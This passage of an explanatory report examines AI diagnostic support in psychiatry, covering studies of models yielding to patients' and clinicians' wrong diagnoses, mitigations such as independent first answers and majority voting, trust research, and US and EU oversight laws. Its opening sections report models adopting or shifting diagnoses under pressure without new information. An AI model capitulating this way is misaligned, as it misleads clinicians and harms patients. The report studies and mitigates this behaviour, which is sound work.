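*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 general medicine cases. A simulated patient described the symptoms and then insisted for three turns on a wrong diagnosis without adding new symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, the models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%.

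However, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of those conversations, usually to one the patient hadn't suggested. Across the models, a patient who expressed doubt without naming a diagnosis caused more changes than most patients who named one. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because the models often started with a wrong answer on the harder cases. But the patient had provided no new information, so there was little reason to change the diagnosis.

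The pressure in this experiment came from patients. If newer models share the tendency that Ping and colleagues found, they would give in to clinicians more often than to patients.

### Ways to keep the model's answer independent

The simplest protection is to get the model's answer before showing it the clinician's opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for conformist models. Telling the model to think independently isn't enough, because their models were told to do so and still absorbed the clinician's list, which was already in the conversation.

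The service also has to save the first answer, since a model can still abandon it. Ping and colleagues found that models gave in 7.0% of the time when a user challenged an answer they had already given, compared with 2.5% when the false claim came with the original question. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts only answers that started out correct.)

The software can hide the model's answer until the clinician has recorded their own, so that the clinician doesn't anchor on it. An independent answer can then be useful even if the model is no better than the clinicians. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, the model that helped settle disagreements had rated the interviews without seeing either clinician's ratings.

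Another option is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. Lopez and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by adding a statement that the clinician lacked confidence in their reasoning and might have made errors. They also tried describing the user as inexperienced, and combining the two. Misleading input had cut GPT-5's inclusion of the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. All three versions eliminated that drop and preserved the benefit of expert input. But they did little to help GPT-5 or Gemini rank the correct diagnosis first after misleading input, and one version made GPT-5 repeat more of the potentially fatal steps.

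The paper's appendix gives an example of the misleading input with the uncertainty statement, but the example contains the expert's list, including the correct diagnosis. This is probably a copying error, because Claude included the correct diagnosis 73% of the time with the uncertainty statement, far below the about 90% it reached with expert input. The discrepancy is still worth checking before a hospital relies on the result.

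A clinician who insists on a diagnosis won't say they are unsure, but the software could add that statement to every message automatically. In the experiment, adding it didn't reduce the benefit of good advice, so doubting a clinician who was right seems to have done little harm.

Lopez and colleagues also tested a majority vote, running each model 20 times on the same case and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average across the models, the share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the share of severely harmful ones from 41.0% to 9.7%. The vote also removed 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps, and 20 runs cost roughly 20 times as much as one.

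The benefit of voting is probably smaller than it looks. The figures before the vote count a step if it appeared in any of the 20 runs, so a service that runs the model once would see fewer of them. Voting also doesn't correct mistakes the model makes consistently. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps after the filter. If a practitioner's note leads the model to answer PTSD in 18 of 20 runs, the vote will also produce PTSD.

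Finally, a service can have the model reason more. This reduced the damage from misleading input for GPT-5 from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, but made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also lost corrigibility, as the table above shows, which is easier to accept if the clinician makes the decision.

### When Ruth's practitioner insists on PTSD

Suppose the practitioner has interviewed Ruth and entered the timeline, including that she has checked the stove and doors since she was nineteen. The software now puts OCD first and lists PTSD as possible. The practitioner writes, "I think this is all trauma."

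That sentence gives an opinion and no new facts. It is also the kind of unsupported professional assertion that swayed some models most, and a past assault can mislead clinicians in this way. A conformist model would probably write a fluent paragraph about how trauma explains the checking. Shoval and colleagues' experiment with five psychiatrists suggests that a colleague on the team who agreed with Ruth's practitioner would make matters worse.

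The practitioner's opinion might still be based on something they observed. Perhaps Ruth froze and lost track of the conversation when the practitioner mentioned the street. The software should ask what the practitioner saw, because an observation like that would make PTSD more likely. It wouldn't explain why the rituals began more than fifteen years ago, so OCD should stay on the list.

A service could separate facts from opinions by rerunning the model with the new observation in the record and the practitioner's diagnosis left out. If the answer changes, the observation changed it, but if it changes only when the diagnosis is included, the diagnosis has steered the model. Lopez and colleagues used this comparison to measure content steering, though nobody seems to have tested it on individual patients in a clinic.

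A trained clinician's judgment is already in the record under the clinician's name, so it isn't lost if the software leaves it out of its own assessment. If the software includes it, the next reader will count it twice.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes what a good reply looks like. A model gets the lowest of five scores if it abandons its reasoning as soon as the user disagrees, and a middling one if it holds its position without explaining why the user's suggestion is wrong. The top score goes to a model that respectfully explains the clinical basis for the disagreement without giving in or becoming rigid. For Ruth, the reply might be:

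*Your diagnosis of PTSD is in the record, and the referral for trauma therapy will go ahead. The software's suggestion is still OCD, possibly with PTSD. Ruth reported washing and checking since her late teens, and the assault was last year. Her avoidance and poor sleep began after the assault and could be symptoms of PTSD. The record doesn't say whether she has nightmares or unwanted memories of the assault, or what she fears will happen if she doesn't check. The answers could change this suggestion.*

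The reply's first sentence leaves the decision to the practitioner without requiring a justification. The reply includes the evidence for and against PTSD, because the practitioner may be right that Ruth has PTSD even if it isn't her only disorder. It also lists the facts that would settle the matter, so the practitioner can check them rather than argue. The software should say this only once. Repeating the objection at every appointment would put pressure on the practitioner, and the software might be wrong.

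The record should then keep dated entries for the clinician's diagnosis, the software's original suggestion and any revisions to it, along with the evidence for each. If Ruth finishes a course of trauma therapy and still checks the locks for hours a day, the next clinician can see that OCD was a possibility from the start and which questions nobody had asked.

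## What makes clinicians and patients trust these tools, and does their trust track accuracy?

Clinicians tend to trust a diagnostic tool when it seems to reason as they do. Patients' trust depends on how well they understand the tool, which condition it is for and who will see their data. None of these factors shows whether the tool is accurate. In the best available comparison of trust with behavior, from dermatology, doctors who trusted the software more followed more of both its correct and its incorrect advice.

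### How Danish psychologists came to trust a screening model

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for an online clinic in Denmark. The clinic treats depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobias, such as fear of heights. The model uses questionnaire answers and background details to predict which of the four treatments a person needs. The psychologists tried it on four invented patients and described their thinking.

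The five clinicians' trust in the model developed in three stages. They first tried to make sense of a prediction by comparing it with the patient's record, then considered how risky it would be to rely on it, and finally decided when they would use it. They were optimistic from the start, since four of them already used generative AI in their private lives and they expected the model to save time. Kelly and colleagues note that more skeptical clinicians might have judged the same screens more harshly.

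The display of uncertainty was important in the second stage. The software makes each prediction 100 times, switching off a random 5% of the model each time, and plots the results as a shape that is wider when the predictions differ more. The psychologists often confused the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they generally understood the shapes. One said a case with heavily overlapping shapes should go to the team for review. This is a sensible trigger for a handover, but it could miss cases where the model is consistently wrong.

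The screen also listed the facts that counted for and against each prediction. This helped with a fictional patient who was afraid of bridges and heights. His questionnaire totals were all low, so the psychologists found him hard to assess, and several missed his answer that he had a phobia. The list drew their attention to that answer, which they could check in his record. They were less convinced when the list included a demographic detail with no obvious connection to the treatment.

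The psychologists had no data on the model's accuracy, so they judged it largely by whether it agreed with them. One trusted it more when it agreed but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". The worry was reasonable because the researchers had trained and tested the model on treatment choices made by the clinic's psychologists. Its balanced accuracy of 79% therefore measures agreement with those choices, including any mistaken ones.

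Ruth would be a hard case for this model because it has to divide its probability among the four treatments, none of them for OCD or PTSD. It could confidently suggest panic disorder because she is anxious and avoids a street. Her description of the rituals would reveal the mistake, but the model does not use free text, which all five psychologists considered a significant limitation. They were generally willing to let the model send clear cases to an interview if it took suicide risk into account, but not to let it diagnose people or turn them away.

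### The AI label and the severity of the case

An older experiment, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023), tested whether psychiatrists rate the same advice differently when they think it comes from AI. Most of the 83 participants were trainees, and most worked at one Canadian hospital. They read notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation, some of which were deliberately wrong. One group believed that AI had produced this material, and the other believed that the patient's psychiatrist had written it. The average ratings of the recommendations, out of 5, were as follows:

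| | Labeled as AI | Labeled as a psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 3.13 | 3.61 |
| Wrong recommendation | 1.75 | 1.86 |

The AI label lowered ratings of correct recommendations and had little effect on ratings of wrong ones, although this contrast could be due to chance. Correctness affected ratings much more than the label did. This is encouraging, but the wrong recommendations contradicted treatment guidelines, and one was to reduce the dose of a drug that was working. A suggestion of PTSD for Ruth would be much harder to recognize as wrong.

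The psychiatrists were less critical of poor summaries. Although they had the full notes, they still gave summaries that left out relevant facts an average rating of 2.95, compared with 3.60 for good ones. They also rated AI-labeled summaries lower whether they were good or bad, so a general dislike of AI didn't help them pick out the bad ones. The psychiatrists only rated the material, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have acted on it. Attitudes may also have changed since then.

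Clinicians' trust also depends on how sick the patient is, at least outside psychiatry. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, most of them in intensive care or emergency medicine. Of these, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, compared with 47% for deteriorating patients and 44% for critically ill ones. Strong distrust rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for critically ill ones.

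The survey used hypothetical cases, so it can't show whether the clinicians' trust tracked accuracy. They may simply have been thinking about the harm an error could do.

The Danish psychologists likewise trusted their model more for screening than for diagnosis. But a low-risk stage can still matter. Ruth's PTSD label, for example, first appears in her intake report.

### What patients say

Perfalk, Bernstorff and Danielsen (2024) report the main experiment on psychiatric patients' trust in *Patient trust in the use of machine learning-based clinical decision support systems*. They invited 6,000 patients of a Danish regional psychiatric service to an online survey, and 992 completed it. One group saw four slides about how machine-learning systems work and could support clinicians, a second saw four slides about ordinary clinical decisions, and a third saw none.

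Patients who had read slides about machine learning had about 5% higher trust and 3% lower distrust than those who had read slides about ordinary decisions. Compared with patients who saw no slides, their trust was 4% higher and their distrust 4% lower. *Receiving Information on Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services* (2025) reports a parallel experiment with 780 psychiatric staff, in which similar information raised trust by 5% and reduced distrust by 3% to 4%.

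These effects are small, and Perfalk and colleagues measured them immediately, so they may not last. The slides also described this kind of software in general, so patients became more trusting without learning whether the system their own clinic might use worked well. A service that explains its software, whether by choice or because the law requires it, should probably include how often the software is wrong and for whom. Patients may well welcome this. When asked whether an explanation of a model's treatment recommendation was important to them, at least half gave the highest answer, 10 out of 10.

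Patients can also trust a recommendation less and still intend to follow it. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,185 American adults in mid-2024 about six medical scenarios. In each, the recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor using a simple risk calculator or a doctor using AI. The published results imply that the odds of trusting the recommendation were about 2.3 times as high for a doctor alone as for a doctor using AI. The odds of being likely to follow it were almost the same for both.

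In one scenario, the recommendation was to have a psychiatric evaluation because of risk factors for depression. Participants trusted this recommendation less than one to treat a relative for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and were much less willing to act on it. These comparisons combine all three sources, so they may reflect attitudes to psychiatric evaluation more than attitudes to AI. The depression scenario was the only one in which a doctor alone was the most popular choice, at 42%. Another 40% preferred a doctor with a risk calculator and 18% a doctor with AI. In the other five scenarios, a doctor with a risk calculator was the most popular choice.

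The preference for calculators may be partly a result of the survey's wording. The survey described calculators' predictions as easy to explain and AI predictions as not always so. That description doesn't fit all AI, since some current models are as simple as a calculator.

Other surveys also suggest that trust is harder to earn in psychiatry. *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* found more distrust in psychiatry than in three other specialties. The gap was largest for a doctor working with AI, the arrangement most services mean when they promise human oversight.

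AI can also change how patients see their clinician. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, 53% of 500 adults said they would question their mental health professional's assessment if an AI program with 80% accuracy disagreed with it. This is reasonable, because if a clinician and a program are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. Ruth might therefore want to know why her practitioner rejected the software's suggestion, and the practitioner's professional status alone would be a weak reason.

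Survey figures for trust are hard to compare because the questions differ. In *AI-based early mental health screening for local public officials*, 73.8% of 126 respondents trusted AI results more than ordinary questionnaires, although only 3.2% had ever used such a tool. *Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI* reports higher "trust" among psychiatrists with AI training, but the question was whether they believed AI will become an important part of mental health care. A psychiatrist could believe that and still think current tools are unreliable.

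### Trauma, compulsory treatment and who sees the data

Accuracy may not be the main concern for people with vulnerable histories. *Human-centered Perspectives on a Clinical Decision Support System* (Baseman, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine clinicians and seven US veterans about a planned dashboard for prolonged exposure, a PTSD therapy in which patients gradually revisit the traumatic memory and approach reminders of it. All seven veterans had completed the therapy. The dashboard would show questionnaire scores, a checklist for each session, and data on heart rate, movement, location, noise and phone use while patients did their exercises at home. The prototype used made-up data and had no AI predictions.

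Most participants liked the idea. Clinicians thought the data could help explain why a patient wasn't improving. For example, the data might show that someone whose distress never fell during a violent film had been using a music app the whole time. One veteran hoped the data would prove to a clinician that he or she was telling the truth. Others thought it would help them remember their exercises or see their progress.

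Some clinicians trusted the sensors more than they probably should have. One called sensor data "indisputable". Another warned that research on PTSD and bodily responses is a mess and that some patients show little physical reaction. A third described a Black patient whose distress stayed high when he practiced going into a store, because security guards had been following him. A heart-rate graph could have shown that he was still distressed, but he had to explain why.

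The veterans also cared about who would see the data. One was comfortable sharing it "as long as it's not the VA". The VA, the Department of Veterans Affairs, pays disability compensation based partly on how severe a veteran's symptoms are. This veteran knew people who were afraid to admit using cannabis, and worried that others might lose money if they said they felt better. Such fears could make the software less accurate, because patients who distrust the institution may withhold or change information. If Ruth thought her employer or the police could read her intake chat, she might not mention the assault.

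The interviews are useful for identifying concerns but unreliable for estimating how common they are. A clinician on the research team recruited the veterans from a program they had completed, so people who dropped out or had a bad experience are missing.

Research on other trauma survivors mostly concerns chatbots that offer support. In *Perspectives and preferences of domestic violence survivors*, participants expected an AI chatbot to be neutral and valued the prospect of not being judged. Lu, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *Trauma-informed conversational agents for mental health*, studied how users understand trauma-informed care in mental health chatbots. These studies can't show whether survivors would trust a diagnostic system, because a survivor might be willing to tell a chatbot about an assault but object to software using that information to choose a diagnosis.

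The evidence is even thinner for people with past compulsory treatment. Perfalk and colleagues excluded patients who had received coercive treatment, and no study seems to have asked this group about diagnostic AI. Their views could be quite different. In the same experiment, information raised trust less among patients with psychotic and other disorders than among those with mood or anxiety disorders. Rossi and colleagues found that people who reported more discrimination in medical settings trusted recommendations less, whether or not the doctor used software. A leaflet about how the software works would not address the reason for that distrust.

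When a tool fails these patients, they may blame clinicians or trust them less. *Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients*, a survey of 500 adults, found that several vulnerable groups would blame or lose trust in multiple parties, including mental health professionals, if AI caused harm or contradicted an assessment.

### Does trust lead clinicians to follow the right advice?

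Trust could track accuracy in two ways. Clinicians could trust a good tool more than a bad one, or they could trust a tool's correct answers more than its wrong ones. Ruth needs the second kind, since even a good tool might be wrong about her. Her clinician's trust also has to affect what the clinician does. Two experiments from outside psychiatry measured both trust and reliance, and their results suggest different weaknesses.

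Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. The dermatologists gave an answer, saw the software's advice and could then revise their answer. They knew the software was about 80% accurate, but not which of its answers were wrong.

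In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases with AI recommendations. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it and then learned whether it was correct.

| | Küper and colleagues | Choudhury and colleagues |
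|---|---|---|
| Share of advice that was correct | 79% | 48% |
| Response to correct advice | Corrected 10% of their wrong first answers | Accepted 84% |
| Response to wrong advice | Abandoned 14% of their correct first answers | Accepted 50% |

The dermatologists mostly ignored the software. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, when they could have reached 79% by always following it. The nurses and physicians followed recommendations too readily, accepting half of the wrong ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why the two groups responded differently. The dermatologists were specialists who had already committed to an answer, while the second group was mostly nurses, who saw the recommendation before deciding.

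Among the dermatologists, trust predicted how much they relied on the software, but not whether they relied on it at the right times. Those who scored one point higher on a five-point trust scale corrected, on average, about 5 percentage points more of their wrong answers after good advice, but also gave up about 7 points more of their correct answers after bad advice. Trust was a weak predictor of both. The published test statistics imply that it explained about 6% of the variation in corrected answers and 4% of the variation in abandoned ones, although the paper's text gives much higher figures.

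More trust might still have helped these dermatologists. They started out wrong when the advice was right in 1,384 cases, and the reverse was true in 569. If trust caused the differences, one more point of trust would have produced about 69 extra corrections and 40 extra errors. A less accurate tool would have corrected fewer errors and given more bad advice, so the same increase in trust could have done harm. Any program that tries to raise clinicians' trust before anyone knows how accurate the tool is in their clinic runs this risk.

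In the second experiment, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. For a typical nurse with an easier case, the paper's model estimates average trust at about 4.8 for correct advice and 4.0 for wrong advice. Trust in wrong advice was still at the middle of the scale, so it isn't surprising that participants often accepted it. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether lower trust led individual participants to reject recommendations. One of their three trust questions was also about how likely participants were to act on the recommendation, which makes trust and reliance harder to separate.

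Trust also depended on factors that had little to do with the recommendation itself. Participants who already wanted to use AI in their practice gave higher ratings, and those who had trusted the previous recommendation tended to trust the next one. When participants found a case harder, they trusted the software less overall, and their trust seemed to differ less between correct and wrong advice. This last result is exploratory, but if it holds in psychiatry, clinicians would be worst at telling good suggestions from bad ones in ambiguous cases like Ruth's.

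The closest psychiatric evidence is the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, in which wrong advice lowered clinicians' scores. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* points out that these clinicians had rated the wrong recommendations as less useful. They seem to have sensed a problem with the advice but been unable to keep it from affecting their decisions.

An experiment on diagnosis would need to record trust in each suggestion, the clinician's decision and whether the suggestion was right. It would also need to include patients with and without a history of trauma. Until such an experiment is done, a service shouldn't treat high trust in a staff survey as evidence of safe use. It would learn more by counting how often its clinicians accept correct and wrong suggestions.

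## What do laws require of clinicians who use these systems?

Laws on diagnostic AI mostly ensure that a clinician can overrule the system, and do much less to make sure the clinician checks its output properly. Some US states require a therapist to approve any treatment plan that AI produces, while California will require clinics only to protect a clinician's freedom to disagree. Neither these state laws nor the main European rules set a minimum time for review or single out patients with vulnerable histories.

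### States that require approval

US states differ on how much a therapist may rely on AI. Nevada generally limits therapists to using it for administrative tasks, according to the National Law Review (2026), while Maine and Colorado let it draft treatment plans if the therapist approves them. Utah expressly allows mental health chatbots that disclose that they are AI, and the state can waive some rules for individual companies.

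Illinois has one of the stricter laws, *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025. It bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions. AI may produce therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans only with the therapist's "review and approval", which in effect puts them on hold until the therapist approves them. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

The Act also bans two uses of AI even if a professional reviews the output. AI may not "detect emotions or mental states", a phrase the Act doesn't define. It also may not take part in therapeutic communication with clients, which includes any interaction in a clinical setting that is meant to diagnose a mental health problem. A chatbot that asks Ruth about her fears and infers PTSD could well break both rules. But these limits apply to "licensed professionals", a term that covers psychologists, social workers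 and counselors but not physicians, so a psychiatrist could apparently use the same software.

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195*, which took effect on August 12, 2026, has a similar approval rule. It also makes therapists responsible for reviewing any AI output they use for supporting tasks, such as keeping records. AI may collect intake questionnaires, but the Act allows it to hold a therapeutic conversation only if the therapist takes part in real time, and specifies that reviewing the conversation afterwards doesn't count.

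Colorado law would probably allow Ruth's intake chatbot to give the standard depression and anxiety questionnaires. An open conversation about the assault is harder to classify, because it counts as therapeutic communication only if it meets the state's definition of psychotherapy. If it does, Ruth's practitioner would have to take part, and the chatbot would save little time.

The practitioner would need to approve a recommendation of trauma therapy, but it is less clear whether they would need to approve the PTSD label. The Act restricts the use of AI for diagnosis unless the therapist meets certain conditions, yet those conditions mention only therapeutic communication, therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans.

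Neither state defines "review," so Ruth's practitioner would seem to satisfy the wording either by calling her to ask when each symptom began or by approving the plan in five seconds. A licensing board might still consider the five-second approval bad practice under general professional standards.

### California's weaker rule

The final text of California's AB 1979, published in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" so that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when a clinical decision-support system informs a patient's care. The law also bars them from using AI to independently perform clinical work that requires a license. It applies from January 1, 2027 and covers health care in general, including psychiatry.

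An earlier draft, from April, would have required more of clinics. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), they would have had to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on the software's output and that a professional actually exercised independent judgment when approving a decision. If Ruth's practitioner had approved the PTSD label without thinking, the clinic would have broken the law under that draft, but it probably complies with the final version as long as the practitioner was free to reject the label.

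A clinic that ordered its staff to accept the software's diagnoses would presumably violate AB 1979. It is less clear whether a clinic would violate the law by giving a practitioner two hours to approve 40 diagnoses. Someone could argue that the practitioner had no real ability to exercise judgment, but the law sets no minimum review time, and no court has interpreted it yet.

The law relies heavily on a human in the loop, although the bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, concluded that this is "not a panacea". In a statement quoted in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the July version, she cited a 2023 study from general medicine in which help from a systematically biased model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%.

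A second California law, SB 503, requires developers and clinics to make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a foreseeable risk of biased impacts (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 503*, 2026). For those systems, developers must try to reduce the risk and tell clinics what data they used for training and how they tested for bias. Clinics must monitor the systems regularly. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the bill resembles a 2024 federal rule against discrimination through decision-support tools.

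Monitoring can reveal patterns that a clinician reviewing one case at a time would miss. SB 503, however, covers only harm based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex and disability. A psychiatric disorder can count as a disability in California, but a past assault isn't a protected characteristic. A clinic could therefore comply without checking whether its software misses OCD in people who have been assaulted.

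### The veto of SB 903

California nearly adopted a much stricter rule for mental health, SB 903, which would have required a licensed professional's review and approval whenever AI was used to diagnose, triage or screen patients, or to detect their mental states. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) exempted software that gives a patient a standard questionnaire, scores it and sends the result to a professional, as long as it doesn't use the score to judge the patient's condition or how urgently they need care. Under this text, Ruth's depression score could have gone straight to her practitioner, but the inferred PTSD label would have needed approval.

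The bill's supporters included the state's psychological association and its association of marriage and family therapists. They argued in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) that mental health care requires a nuanced understanding of a person's history and social context, and that AI can't reliably pick up subtle cues. But the bill's approval rule applied to all patients, whatever their history.

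Opponents of the bill objected mainly to its effect on intake. Robert Boykin of TechNet, a technology industry group, said that it put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients get care faster (Los Angeles Times, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, 2026). Others argued that it would burden clinicians by making them sign off on even routine AI activity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, objecting to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval" (National Law Review).

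The argument for exempting routine outputs from approval has some merit, because reviewers with fewer outputs to approve could spend longer on each. But it is hard to decide which outputs are routine. Ruth's report would look routine, since it links a recent assault, avoidance and poor sleep to a diagnosis of PTSD. An exemption might therefore remove the check from cases like hers, where the obvious answer is wrong.

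The bill may still become law. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) notes that Newsom praised the bill's goals and urged lawmakers to return to them. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, has said he will reintroduce it in the session that begins on December 7.

### The FDA's exemption for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some decision-support software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA relaxed its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026. For example, it said it would not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option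 is clinically appropriate.

The National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) reports that many companies try to present their products as exempt decision support, and that the FDA's guidance still lacks a definitive position on generative AI. At a November 2025 meeting on mental health products, the agency warned that such systems could misidentify symptoms or miss suicidal thoughts.

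The exemption assumes that clinicians can judge a recommendation if they can see the reasons for it. This is doubtful, because clinicians in the antidepressant experiment did worst when wrong advice came with an explanation. Ruth's report could meet the exemption's condition and still leave out when her checking began.

### Human oversight in Europe

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias. Diagnostic software is generally high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 26 requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

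This rule is more demanding than California's because an organization would breach it by using a reviewer who had no training or support. It still doesn't require anyone to approve each diagnosis. Article 9 also requires developers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but it doesn't mention trauma or earlier misdiagnosis.

These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Under either timetable, the duties don't yet bind developers of diagnostic software that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

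Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which generally require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

A service can usually avoid Article 22 by having a clinician make the decision, but under guidance from European data protection authorities, the clinician's involvement must be meaningful and not just a "token gesture". The clinician must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If Ruth's practitioner approved her referral without opening her answers, that would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

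In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision restricted by the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A court could apply the same reasoning to a psychiatric label that clinicians almost always accept, although a clinician has more reason than a lender to look beyond the system's output.

The rules compare as follows:

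| Rule | What it requires | Vulnerable patients | What counts as real review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Therapist approves treatment plans | Not mentioned | Not defined |
| Colorado HB 26-1195 | Therapist approves treatment plans and joins therapeutic conversations | Not mentioned | Must be live for conversations; otherwise not defined |
| California AB 1979 | Clinic protects the provider's ability to use judgment | Not mentioned | No review required |
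| California SB 503 | Developers and clinics look for bias | Protected characteristics only | No review of individual cases required |
| California SB 903 (vetoed) | Professional approves diagnoses and triage | Not mentioned | Not defined |
| FDA exemption | Professional can check the basis for the advice | Not mentioned | No review required |
| EU AI Act | Trained people can oversee and override the system | Developers consider vulnerable groups | Overseers must be able to recognize automation bias |
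| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated significant decisions, with exceptions | Stricter limits for health data | Meaningful involvement, according to guidance |

### Who is liable for a wrong approval?

A clinician who approves a wrong diagnosis can be liable for the harm it causes, but the mistake alone doesn't prove negligence. Using AI doesn't change the usual standard for physicians, which the Medical Board of California describes as the skill, knowledge and care that other reasonably careful physicians would use in the same circumstances.

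Suppose Ruth told the chatbot that she had been checking the stove since she was nineteen, and her practitioner approved the PTSD label without reading her answers. She would have a fairly strong argument that the practitioner was careless. Her case would be weaker if nobody had recorded when the checking began, because she would have to show that a careful practitioner would have asked. Wislocki's experiment suggests that many clinicians would make the same mistake, which makes it harder to prove that a particular one fell below the ordinary standard.

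State AI laws can add to the duties that regulators impose on clinicians. Illinois allows therapists to use AI only if they maintain "full responsibility" for its outputs, with no exception for errors they couldn't have noticed. The Illinois law sets civil penalties but doesn't specify how a court should divide damages. In Colorado's law, the sentence on therapists' liability for defects caused by a developer or by the organization that deployed the system limits only the section on advertising and marketing, so it isn't a general immunity.

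The main objection to holding the reviewer responsible is that the reviewer can't detect some errors from the information available. Ruth's practitioner might have three minutes, no access to the transcript and a summary that leaves out Ruth's remark about being nineteen. The developer built the summary tool, and the service bought it and set the workload. If the practitioner takes all the blame, the developer and the service don't have much reason to fix the problem.

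The ordinary standard of care resolves part of this objection, since a clinician isn't negligent for missing something that no careful colleague would have caught. Clinicians would also have less reason to check the output if they weren't responsible for it. But whether a colleague could have caught the error depends on how much time and information the service provides. For example, a clinician given half an hour and a transcript could easily find Ruth's remark.

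California lawmakers struggled to divide responsibility between clinicians and their employers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version of SB 903 made employers responsible for legally deploying the tools they chose, while clinicians still had to use them appropriately. The final version held clinicians responsible for their own use of any tool, but protected them from discipline under the bill if a violation resulted solely from a feature they couldn't control in software their employer required. That protection didn't extend to malpractice lawsuits.

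AB 2575, which Newsom vetoed on the same day, dealt with lawsuits directly. A developer could argue that the practitioner's approval was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between an earlier mistake and the harm, and that the developer therefore owes Ruth nothing. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have barred developers and clinics from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software was a superseding cause. They could still have argued that the clinician was partly at fault.

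A jury might think the developer and the service were each 40% at fault and the practitioner 20%. If the developer and the service both won on the superseding-cause argument, only the practitioner would remain liable. AB 2575 would have ruled out that result and left the parties to argue about their shares of fault.

The veto leaves defendants free to argue that a reviewer's later mistake was a superseding cause of the harm, but this argument may fail. Courts are generally reluctant to accept it if the mistake was foreseeable, and research on automation bias makes it quite foreseeable that a reviewer will miss some errors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that state law already prevents defendants from claiming that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

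Clinicians can also be punished for rejecting the software's advice. AB 2575 would have stopped employers from punishing workers solely for overriding a system or relying on it. A coalition of hospitals, physicians and insurers objected in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that employers could not act when a worker's override harmed a patient. A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) had raised a similar concern about an earlier draft. The final version was more balanced than these criticisms suggest, since it preserved workers' duty to meet the standard of care and let employers show that they had acted for another reason.

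Hospitals still have reason for concern, because clinicians do overturn correct answers. But if employers investigate overrides more often than approvals, a worried clinician's safest choice is to agree with the software. A service could treat wrong overrides and wrong approvals more fairly by recording what the clinician could see, how much time they had and what they asked the patient. That record would help a careful clinician defend a decision that turned out to be wrong, and it would be evidence against a service that had made careful review impossible.

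## How do programs in use arrange human review?

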